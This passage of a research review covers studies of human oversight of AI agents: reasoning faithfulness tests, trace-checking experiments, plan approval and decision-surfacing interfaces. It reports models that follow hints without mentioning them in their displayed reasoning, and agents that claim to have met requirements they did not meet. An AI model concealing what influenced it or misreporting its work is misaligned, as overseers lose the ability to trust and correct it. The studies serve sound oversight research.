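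The framework would not have prevented the problem with the aquarium trip either, because the version the researchers tested takes its requirements from the user's goal at the start, and the teacher's goal didn't mention residency. The report would have shown a price, supported by good evidence from the aquarium's website, and no discrepancy.

### Whether displayed reasoning reveals what influenced an answer

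Logs don't record why a model gave an answer, so researchers introduce a possible cause and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

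Anthropic's 2025 study by Chen and colleagues used this method and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had swayed it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites those figures and extends the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Their rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent this time, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader standard for what counts as a mention. No single percentage describes how faithful a model's reasoning is, because the result depends on the scoring method and the kind of hint. Two scoring methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave averages of 69.7 and 82.6 per cent. Models mentioned an answer key obtained without authorisation 79 per cent of the time, but a reminder of their own supposed earlier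 answer only 36 per cent of the time.

Most users read the answer and skip the reasoning, if the product shows any. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint, and searched the reasoning and the answer for words connected with that hint. The words appeared in the reasoning but not the answer in 55.4 per cent of cases, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. Somebody who reads only the answer would therefore see them in about a third of cases. The search is crude, since a model can write "professor" without disclosing that the hint influenced it.

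A model's reasoning text reveals its use of a hint more reliably when the hint takes work to follow. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. ("CoT", or chain of thought, is another name for the reasoning text.) A simple hint placed the wrong answer in a label next to the question, while a complex hint gave a rule, such as a piece of arithmetic, that the model had to work out first.

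All eleven models followed simple hints more often than expected by chance. The rate at which GPT-5.5 followed these hints without mentioning them was 38 percentage points above chance, compared with only 3 points for two of the open models. With complex hints, this rate fell close to chance for most models. Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but it nearly always disclosed this in its reasoning.

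This fits Emmons and colleagues' 2025 argument that a model that can't do a calculation in one pass has to write it out, where a reader can see it. The experiment can't show whether models ignored the complex hints because they couldn't solve them or because working through them openly made the models less likely to follow them. Dhoot and colleagues also found that models often wrote out their reasoning when they didn't need to, but warn that models might stop doing this if training penalises what a monitor can see.

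Much of what influences agents arrives through tools, and their reasoning may disclose these influences less often than those in a user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models questions along with signs of the user's preferences, such as political leaning. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, as it might if an agent read an email or a browsing history. On all 15 models, when the answer followed the preference, the decision to follow it was less likely to be stated in the reasoning if the text had come through a tool. Instructing the models to attribute each influence to its source narrowed this difference on seven models and widened it on four. On some of the seven, the difference narrowed mainly because the reasoning disclosed the influence of the user's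 message less often.

Researchers also disagree about the purpose of the reasoning text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews the debate. Some researchers regard the text as a working state that was never meant to communicate, and others find that models keep writing out reasoning long after they have reached an answer.

As of late 2026, a model's displayed reasoning is fairly good evidence about influences it has to work through, but weak evidence about simple ones. The mistakes in everyday disputes are probably mostly simple. A model can use the wrong order's date, or assume that pupils live in the state, without any calculation that would have to appear in the text. If the reasoning mentions the residents' rate, the teacher has a useful lead, but if it doesn't, the teacher learns very little.

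### One output and a whole run

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of one answer may not explain what an agent did. Zhu and colleagues describe a perception error at one step that limits the agent's reasoning two steps later, affects its choice of tool at step four and causes a visible failure only at step seven. Each output becomes input for the next, so every later step can be reasonable given what came before. Their paper is an argument and reports no experiment, but the refund case shows how it works:

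- At step 1, the agent searches the customer's orders and retrieves the toaster.
- At step 3, it calculates 51 days from 10 February.
- At step 5, it compares 51 with the limit of 30 and refuses.

An explanation of step 5 would be that 51 is more than 30. This is true and faithful to the computation, but useless to the customer, because the mistake happened at step 1. Tracing the refusal back to that mistake requires a record like the one that listed the toaster order as the source of the date.

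Zhu and colleagues add that explanations of different parts of a system are hard to combine. A method might highlight the words that most affected the model's choice, while the log lists the actions that followed, but there is no common scale for judging which of the two caused a failure. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports that agents generally carried out the decisions they had stated, but failed to draw the correct conclusions from their own reasoning. Users therefore can't assume that an agent's decision follows from its reasoning, even when the reasoning looks sensible.

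### What a true record leaves open

Almost all the evidence on agents' reports comes from coding agents. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for recordings of other kinds of agent and found that one candidate collection stored actions and screen coordinates but none of the agent's own text. Nobody can yet say how often shopping or refund agents misreport their work, and the 37 per cent figure may be too high or too low for them.

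An accurate log can still be of little use if it is too long or too technical to read. In the typical coding session, the user would have to pick out the decisive line from 59, in a format designed for programmers, and recognise it as the mistake. Finding out whether people can do this takes experiments with people, because tests that compare one record with another don't measure it.

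## Experiments in which people check an agent's work from its trace

Researchers test whether people can use a trace by showing them an agent's work, some of it wrong, and counting the errors they catch. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest tests, three studies of 12 people each. All three used Magentic-UI, a research interface for an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files.

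### What a user of Magentic-UI sees

Before the agent starts, Magentic-UI shows a plan that the user can edit. While the agent works, one panel lists the steps of the plan, describes each action and summarises each group of actions. A second panel keeps regular screenshots and shows the live browser, which the user can take over at any point. Clicking an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot, so a patient user could reconstruct most of what happened. The agent asks for approval before it does anything irreversible, and it ends with a summary headed "Final Answer".

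The participants in the first study worked for a large technology firm and already knew about agents. Each ran three tasks at once because the researchers wanted to see how people check an agent they are not watching constantly. The table covers the attempts that ran to the end, and its scores are for the person and the agent together.

| Task | Finished attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online basket | 9 | 1 |
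| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

The scoring was generous. Only one of the ten tuna lists was fully correct, and four others passed because they were reasonable or because the participant had noticed the gap and didn't mind. In the one failed pizza order, the participant read in the trace that the basket held three items and believed it, but the basket held two.

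In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three reached the right total. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, the opposite of the mistake in the teacher's case. Two of the 12 participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other because they happened to look at the right moment. The researchers accepted the assumption unless the participant had specified otherwise, so it doesn't explain the ten failures.

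The agent's assumption about residency seems to have depended on the website's layout. It consistently assumed that visitors were residents on the site of a children's museum, which lists all its prices on one page, and that they weren't on the aquarium's site, where residents have to tick a box. A user who had learned the agent's behaviour on one site would have mispredicted it on the other.

Many participants looked mainly at the final result, or opened the trace only when something seemed odd. The final message reveals little about the work behind it. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a language model only the closing messages of coding agents, it could recover about a fifth of the logged actions. But the full trace was long and repetitive, and participants found it hard to resume after doing something else. Participants who noticed a problem didn't always check it. One saw that the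 agent was "not on the official website, which kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

An obvious remedy for an overly long trace is to summarise it. In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand and showed them to 12 employees of a large technology firm, eight of whom had taken part in the first study. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation version was a short paragraph justifying the answer, with links to screenshots. The specification listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with each requirement ticked or unticked. Participants judged finished answers to be correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm, and could always open the full trace.

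| Summary | Wrong answers judged rightly | Right answers judged rightly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The figures in the first column correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each summary also had its own set of tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. Participants' written comments on their decisions are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, the reason they gave most often was that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

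This is an easy mistake to make, because a sensible list of steps follows from the task itself. Anyone working out the aquarium saving would open the ticket page, find the prices, multiply by four and compare the total with the cost of the passes. A flowchart of those steps looks the same whether the agent read the youth price or made it up. Suppose that half of an agent's answers are right, and that its steps look reasonable in 95 per cent of the runs that end well and 90 per cent of those that end badly. After seeing reasonable steps, the chance that the answer is right is

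$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.90} \approx 0.51$$

So the user has learned almost nothing, although recognising one's own method in the agent's steps feels like having checked them.

A process summary helps people notice when a whole step is missing. One participant caught an error because the agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child, which the task required. People also struggled with the specification, which left out the process. One said it tore the context apart, and participants went back to the full trace eight times when using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because every claim had a screenshot, and several had not looked at every screenshot.

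On average, participants ranked the original Magentic-UI trace last for overall preference, but the eight who also ranked the displays by usefulness for checking the agent's work put it first.

### A faster interface that caught no more errors

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it opened the relevant line and screenshot. Twelve new participants, again from a large technology firm, judged eight answers each, four with a version of the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

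People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace (*g* = −0.65). Accuracy rose only slightly, from 73 to 77 per cent (*g* = 0.18, with a margin of uncertainty from −0.52 to 0.94). Working back from the published averages shows that this rise came from right answers, of which participants rejected two with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the redesign did not help them find more errors.

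When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the ordinary trace (*g* = 0.85). The estimates are rough. The interval around the gain in speed includes zero, and the one around the rise in confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88. But if the rise in confidence is real, it is a serious drawback, because someone who has missed an error but feels unsure may look again before paying.

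The green ticks are a likely cause. The researchers placed them by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. One participant said, "It just seems like it's 100% confident." A product that generated ticks from the agent's reports would have the same weakness unless it checked those reports against the log.

Accuracy may have stayed flat because many participants redid the task in the browser, which would have reduced any difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. The study doesn't show whether an interface that speeds up checking would then help more, because people would check when they otherwise wouldn't, or less, because they would glance at the ticks and stop. Participants liked the list of assumptions, and other experiments have extended this idea by showing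 people the alternatives an agent did not take.

### Mistakes that give no signal

Participants in those studies knew they had to judge whether an answer was right. In ordinary work, people also have to decide whether an answer needs a closer look. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent whose output the researchers controlled. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a silent defect: it passed the automatic checks but broke a stated requirement. In the other two, it visibly failed the checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

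Participants readily spotted the visible failures, and they couldn't hand in a task until the checks passed. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was almost the same whether they had fixed the defect or missed it: 4.30 and 4.12 in the first round of three tasks, and 4.22 and 3.94 in the second. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed it. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, though repairing code accounts for some of the difference.

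Most of the people who missed a defect had done some checking. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example, testing a cancelled charge, or asking the agent in general terms to check its work wouldn't reveal this. A person could find the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, because the balance should then be zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced all 71 cases through these stages. In six, the participant relied on the required checks alone. In another 23, the participant added only generic checks. Forty cases included a check aimed at a specific risk in the task, and 35 of those produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of the 35, the participant had the evidence on screen but didn't recognise what it meant. Participants recognised the defect in the other 30 and fixed it in 26 of those. Two more defects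 were fixed in other ways.

Participants improved with experience. They fixed 28 per cent of the silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. In the second round, more of their checks were aimed at the right thing and they read the results better, but they didn't check more often (about 92 per cent did something beyond the required checks in the first round and 91 per cent in the second). Their confidence did not become more reliable. The averages depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since participants fixed 75 per cent of those in the easiest task and 8 per cent in the hardest.

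A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, as users had described in interviews for the same paper, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the comparison is at most suggestive. If it holds up, this extra care would rarely help people supervising a good agent, because nearly every task would follow a correct one.

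### Approving the plan before the agent acts

Another approach is to involve people before the agent acts. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) recruited 347 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and analysed the results of 248, excluding mainly those who had failed attention checks. An agent carried out six everyday tasks for them in a simulated environment, including paying a credit card bill, booking flights and setting an alarm. Three of its plans were sound and three had flaws. Participants were split into four groups, which differed in whether they could edit the plan and whether they could approve or correct each action as the agent worked.

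After seeing each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to produce a correct result. He and colleagues scored an answer as calibrated if the person trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. The average score was about 0.50 in every group, which is what someone would score by trusting all six plans. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, the group averages imply that about 87 per cent trusted the flawed plans and about the same share trusted the sound ones.

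This measure is a little harsh, because a flawed plan can still work. The agent paid the credit card bill correctly in 78 per cent of fully automatic runs despite an imperfect plan. A currency exchange is a fairer test, because its flawed plan failed in every automatic run. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step, and the agent could take only one action per step. At least 80 per cent of participants who couldn't edit the plan still trusted it. Only 10 to 13 per cent of those who could edit it ended up with a correct result, although they had learned the one-action rule in a tutorial.

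Editing also damaged plans that had been fine. The alarm task succeeded in 95 per cent of fully automatic runs, but in only 75 per cent of runs where people could edit the plan and the agent then carried it out unsupervised. For a trip to Japan, the agent had a correct plan but usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. The result was right in 6 per cent of fully automatic runs and in 23 per cent of runs where people couldn't edit the plan but approved each action. Most of these people therefore let the wrong itinerary through.

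Across all six tasks, 54 per cent of results were correct when people were not involved, 53 per cent when they controlled only the actions, 47 per cent when they controlled only the plan and 56 per cent when they controlled both. These differences were not statistically reliable. Involvement increased people's mental workload and lowered their confidence. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so its success rates are a poor guide to current agents. The finding that participants were willing to trust a tidy plan is probably less outdated, since newer models write tidier plans.

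### Steering the agent step by step

An action is easier to approve if the user can see what it does. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built PISTA, an Excel assistant that stops whenever it changes data or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each stop, it explains the step and shows the formula and the cells the formula reads and changes. The user can ask a question or correct just that step. If later steps depend on the correction, PISTA redoes them on a separate branch and keeps the original so the user can compare the two.

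Twelve graduate students and four financial analysts each did one task with PISTA and another with a stripped-down version that changed the spreadsheet in one go and then summarised its changes. The tasks included calculating prices from a lookup table and removing duplicate entries, and each had five scored parts.

Participants strongly preferred PISTA. They found it more helpful, felt more in control and said the agent's changes were easier to follow. Their instructions were also shorter, at 13 words instead of 28, because they could correct one step without restating the whole task. When asked to explain what the agent had done and why, they gave fuller answers. Raters counted each mention of a step, a mechanism, a formula, an error or a specific cell, and the average was 4.38 with PISTA and 2.94 with the other version (*p* = 0.015; a gap this large would be unlikely if the two versions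 had the same effect).

The finished spreadsheets were hardly better. Participants completed 53 per cent of the parts correctly with PISTA and 50 per cent without it. They identified 2.12 problems per session with the tool and 1.75 without it, but that count includes problems that the tool itself flagged, and Sabouri and colleagues don't report the difference as significant. The richer explanations show that participants could better describe what the agent did, although some of the wording was on the screen for them to repeat. They don't show that participants could predict the agent's next mistake.

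Sabouri's team argues that people catch more errors when they take part in the work than when they review it afterwards. The participants' accounts support this better than the scores do, but one account suggests the opposite: a participant trusted PISTA more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Only six of the 16 participants used the feature that showed the underlying formulas, which was the most direct way to check a step.

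Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants, in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person had to be involved. The agent took fewer problematic actions under the strategies built around a plan, but participants were not correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they were visible. No strategy was rated best on every measure. Whether participants stepped in depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to call for a decision.

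This finding is more encouraging about plans than those of He and colleagues, though the two studies used different agents and measures. A plan may be useful mainly because it helps the agent avoid problems, even if the person approving it can't tell a good plan from a bad one. In that case, developers should judge a plan-approval screen by what the agent does next, and shouldn't treat the user's approval as evidence that the plan is sound.

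### Who did the checking, and what they checked

Most participants in these studies had more technical skill than a typical lay user. All three Magentic-UI studies recruited technology employees, and the silent-defect experiment required participants to know Python. In that experiment, beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Someone who can't program and asks an agent for code would presumably do worse than the beginners, even if they had often used agents.

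For other tasks, the useful knowledge isn't technical. A parent who has been to the aquarium may spot a wrong ticket price faster than a software engineer would. The Prolific sample, the closest to the general public, did no better than chance at telling sound plans from flawed ones. But nobody has run the silent-defect design on shopping or household bills with people who know those things well.

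Most of the experiments also used tasks whose answers researchers could mark right or wrong, which is often impossible outside the laboratory. In the first Magentic-UI study, three participants noticed that the aquarium's prices changed from day to day. The average, highest and weekend prices were all reasonable bases for a budget, and the three participants wanted different calculations. Other participants changed their order after seeing the menu, and one was content with five recipes out of six. A trace can show such people what the agent did, but whether the result is an error depends on preferences they may form only while reading the trace.

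The error rate was also artificial. Half of the answers in the third Magentic-UI study were wrong, and a user whose agent fails once in 50 tasks has much less reason to stay alert. The participants could also open the whole trace, rerun a step or look up the answer themselves, whereas the refused kettle customer would see only what the shop chose to send.

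## Experiments that show people the choices an agent made for them

A request is underspecified when it leaves open a choice that affects the result, as the teacher's request for aquarium tickets did. Even a faithful trace records only the option the agent chose. While designing their spreadsheet assistant, Sabouri and colleagues found that users noticed choices the request had left open only after the agent had acted on them and often didn't know which alternatives to consider.

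### Good answers to a different question

*AM-Bench* (2026) suggests that completing a task is weak evidence that an agent met the user's constraints. When a constraint was missing or ambiguous, agents' task completion fell by only 2 percentage points, but their compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, found something similar with agents that search the literature and write long, cited reports. They removed details from complete research questions, then scored the answers against the original questions. When they removed the mention of surgery from a question about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy, the agent's answer shifted towards patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Across the tests, citations supported the agents' claims about as often as they did with the complete questions,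 so checking the references would not have exposed the problem.

With all the targeted details removed, 48 to 93 per cent of runs showed no sign that the agent had noticed anything missing, depending on the agent and the set of questions. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13 to 18 per cent of runs, and the other two agents did so in at most 2 per cent.

### One analysis or several

In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose that an agent work out several acceptable ways to do a task, then show them all together, with the result of each. They tested the idea on data analysis, where researchers already use a similar method called "multiverse analysis", running many defensible versions of an analysis to see how much the answer depends on choices such as which variables to include.

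The 48 participants, recruited mainly through a university, knew some statistics but were not experts. They considered two questions: whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, and whether size affects capuchin monkeys' chances of winning a fight. For each question the researchers used nine analyses that experts had judged defensible, with results ranging from negative to positive. The procedure had three steps:

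1. The participant gave a first estimate by moving a line on a scale, and set a range of plausible values around it.
2. The participant studied the agent's work, which was a single analysis for one question and either three or nine analyses for the other.
3. With the results out of sight, the participant gave a final estimate and range.

The screen for the single analysis showed the agent's choices, the reasons for them and the code. The version with several analyses added a grid, with a column for each analysis and a row for each possible choice, so participants could see which choices went with which results.

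### How far people moved towards the agent's figure

To measure reliance, Grunde-McLaughlin's team used the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the agent's figure that a person moves after seeing it:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{agent's figure} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose someone first says 10, sees an agent's figure of 30 and settles on 25. The weight is (25 − 10) / (30 − 10), or 0.75, because the person moved three quarters of the way to the agent's figure. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the agent's figure, and 1 means they adopted it.

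A high weight can be reasonable if the agent's figure is good, but it counted as overreliance here because the single analysis was always the lowest or highest of the nine. When participants saw several analyses, the researchers measured movement towards an extreme result in the same way.

| Measure | Difference when people saw several analyses | Effect size (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice on an extreme result | 0.28 lower | −0.63 (−0.99 to −0.24) |
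| Distance of the final estimate from the middle result | 0.95 standardised units shorter | −0.38 (−0.76 to 0.00) |
| Width of the plausible range | 2% of the scale wider | 0.09 (−0.23 to 0.39) |
| Time spent reviewing | 138 seconds longer | 0.96 (0.68 to 1.25) |
| Mental load from the task's complexity | 0.67 points higher out of 9 | 0.40 (0.10 to 0.70) |
| Mental load from the presentation | 0.41 points higher out of 9 | 0.31 (−0.06 to 0.67) |
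| Productive mental effort | 0.18 points higher out of 9 | 0.17 (−0.17 to 0.50) |

In the worked example, a weight 0.28 lower would give a final estimate of about 19 instead of 25. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call this effect very large, but they use thresholds devised for correlations. By Cohen's convention, it lies between medium and large.

The prediction that people would become less certain did worst. Participants saw defensible analyses that disagreed even about the direction of the effect. Their answers moved towards the middle, but the range they considered plausible hardly widened. The researchers put the probability of any widening at 74 per cent, which is weak support. So the display made people less likely to adopt an extreme answer but did little to show them how uncertain the answer was.

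Some features of the experiment probably made the display look more effective than it is. A typical single analysis would mislead people less than the most extreme of nine. The display also included the middle result, so it's not surprising that people ended up closer to it. Five participants described anchoring on it. The researchers also departed from their preregistered plan by dropping weights below −0.5 or above 1.5 after finding large outliers.

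A more important limit is that nothing in the participants' own circumstances made one analysis right for them. The aquarium teacher needed to recognise the price that fitted a particular group of pupils, whereas nobody in the experiment had a stake in the monkeys. The results show that seeing alternatives makes people less attached to one arbitrary answer, but not that people pick the alternative that suits them. One participant chose the analysis closest to their existing beliefs.

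### Three paths or nine

In the multiple version, half of the participants saw three analyses (the lowest, middle and highest results) and half saw all nine. With nine, the weight of advice was slightly lower still (effect −0.20) and final estimates were a little closer to the middle (−0.24). People also reported more load from the task's complexity (0.22) and slightly less productive effort (−0.14). The intervals for all four effects include zero by a wide margin, so this comparison can't settle how many paths to show. Three seems a sensible starting point, but an agent has to run all the analyses to find the lowest, middle and highest results, so showing only three mainly saves reading time rather than computation.

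Few people would have come up with the alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific variable or statistical model to use instead. Another ten wanted to change the variables or model but didn't say how. Two thirds preferred the version with several analyses.

Extra options don't always help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered questions after seeing a model's two best candidate answers. Their accuracy rose well above usual when the model was right, but did not meaningfully improve when the model was wrong. Unlike the multiverse, this task had correct answers, and a second suggestion from the same model was a poor check on the first.

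### Showing choices while the agent works

A display of finished paths comes too late if the agent has already paid or sent an email. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried to show choices earlier. After interviewing 12 daily users of agents, they built Sidecar, a browser extension that puts a second chat beside the agent's own. It produces short "decision cards", each showing a choice the agent made that the user had not specified.

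Sidecar starts working when the browser sends the user's request. It collects the conversation, the agent's reasoning text as it appears, the code or images produced so far, and anything the user has typed but not sent. Once there is enough material, a small, fast language model looks for choices that the request left open. In Pu's illustration, a user asks for a web app to organise a shared meal, and a card shows the formula the agent chose to calculate the number of dishes from the number of guests. Clicking the card opens the relevant code. Other cards suggest directions to explore, such as tracking allergies. Sidecar can show more cards during longer waits, and it removes outdated ones.

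A language model generates the cards, so they can be wrong. It works from what the agent writes and produces, so the cards can also miss a choice that leaves no clear sign there. The experiment did not measure how many of the agent's choices the cards captured.

The 16 participants worked at a large technology company and regularly used agents. Each did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with Sidecar and one without, either making short videos or building small web tools. They could do whatever they liked during the waits, which typically lasted a little over a minute. They spent 35 per cent of the waiting time in other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13 per cent when they had it. Their median rating for "my attention drifted away" was 6 out of 7 without Sidecar and 3 with it.

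Participants also agreed more strongly that they had considered alternatives they would not have thought of on their own (a median of 6 instead of 4). Some of this increase is to be expected, because Sidecar supplied alternatives. On the questions most relevant to the decision cards, ratings for "I noticed choices the AI made that I had not asked for" went from 5 to 6, and ratings for understanding what the AI was doing went from 4.5 to 5, but neither change was statistically reliable. Both measures are self-reports, and the researchers did not plant an unwanted choice to test whether participants would catch it.

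The interviews were more positive. Six participants said they had discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still running. One realised that the agent was building the wrong sort of game and stepped in. In the session without Sidecar, the same person had not understood what the agent was doing until they saw the finished interface. Sidecar combined a chat, decision cards and suggestions, so Pu and colleagues can't say which part produced which effect.

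The median rating for mental demand doubled, from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. Some of the increase came from thinking about the task, which participants welcomed, and some from working out what a card meant and how it related to the agent's work. A designer who didn't code saw cards about an algorithm she had been happy to leave to the agent, but she wanted to know where the spacing and fonts had come from.

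### Asking the user first

Instead of showing people the choices it made, an agent could ask them before it acts. Neither the Path Maps study nor the Sidecar study included an agent that did this, so they can't show which approach prevents more mistakes. Separate experiments have tested the effects of asking.

Clearer instructions help agents. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), clarifying the task in advance raised GPT-5's success rate from 58 to 68 per cent, with smaller gains for two other models. But some ambiguities appear only after the agent starts work, and targeted feedback after a failed run raised GPT-5's rate to 73 per cent.

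An agent also has to ask about the right things. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents with simulated users, only 24 per cent of 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53 per cent were about one the user had already stated. Questions can also make a task fail. When one agent asked which year the user meant, all four simulated users named a year for which the website had no data, and all four runs failed. The original request had worked without the question.

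*From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for engineers, with an agent that turns a written brief into a design problem for software to solve. Letting the agent ask questions fixed all six remaining misreadings but produced 45 questions about tasks the brief had fully specified. Restricting questions to points the agent had marked as assumptions removed those 45 but lost three correct results, because the agent didn't ask about its own assumptions.

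Answering questions first also affects how carefully people check a recommendation. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people recommendations for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Two of every three recommendations broke one of the stated requirements.

| | No questions first | Two questions first |
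|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Right recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The questions raised acceptance of right and wrong recommendations by similar amounts. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations matched people's preferences, whereas the other group got options chosen at random. But people were most likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about (60 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for a mistake elsewhere). For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to install a smart lock themselves, then recommend a suitable lock that would arrive after the deadline. Zheng and colleagues suggest that asking about part of a task makes that part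 feel settled.

This may depend on what happens to the answers. Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, built a coding assistant that asks yes-or-no design questions, gives the case for each answer and keeps the user's decisions in an editable list, with tests for each decision. The 14 programmers in the study understood the finished code more accurately than when they used an ordinary planning agent. They could check the code against the list, whereas Zheng's participants had only the original brief.

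Asking the user works best when the agent identifies an important choice and the user can answer without seeing the consequences. Showing alternatives works better when the answer depends on those consequences, such as whether a cheaper fare is worth an early start. Neither method works if the agent doesn't identify the choice.

### Whether the extra effort is worth it

Reviewing alternatives takes time, but the effort could also be how the aid works, since people who think harder about a result should be slower to accept it. One Path Maps participant said of the version with several analyses, "I felt like I did more work", and contrasted this with relying on the AI.

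The measurements only partly support this. Productive effort rose less than the other two kinds of load, and the study did not test whether the people who worked harder were the ones who relied less on the extreme result. Some of the load from complexity was probably unavoidable, because the question was more complicated than a single analysis suggested. The load from presentation seems more avoidable, and several participants asked for simpler overviews and ways to filter the paths.

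*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the kind of effort matters more than the amount. In the study, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with planted errors. Before making a final judgement, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to imagine an important step changing or failing, a third did both and a fourth did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental load. Doing both exercises had no clear further benefit and may have been worse. Participants nevertheless thought that imagining a step changing or failing was more helpful than looking for assumptions.

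The added effort is therefore probably both a drawback and part of how these aids work. The useful part seems to be considering what the agent assumed, while better design could reduce the effort of deciphering a grid or relating a card to the agent's work. Both take time. An extra 138 seconds is short when a school is about to book an outing for 56 people, but it would add up to over an hour a week for someone who delegates 30 small tasks in that time. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, discussing their Magentic-UI studies, say that designers still need to work out which choices justify an interruption and how to make users aware of the rest.

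## Experiments with displayed reasoning and written explanations

An agent can give reasons for what it does, either in the model's displayed reasoning or in an explanation written for the user. Whether this text helps people is a separate question from whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer. An unfaithful explanation can contain an obvious mistake that alerts the reader to a wrong answer, and a faithful one can be so long that the reader gives up and accepts the answer. Researchers therefore show people right and wrong answers with different explanations and record which answers they accept. Most of these experiments use puzzles and exam questions, so they provide little evidence about agents that take actions.

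### What earlier decision aids showed

Researchers tested software that advises people on decisions long before models could write out their reasoning. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). For example, if doctors alone read 80 per cent of scans correctly, the software alone reads 90 per cent, and the two together read 86 per cent, the software improves the doctors' results, but more scans would be read correctly if the doctors always accepted its reading.

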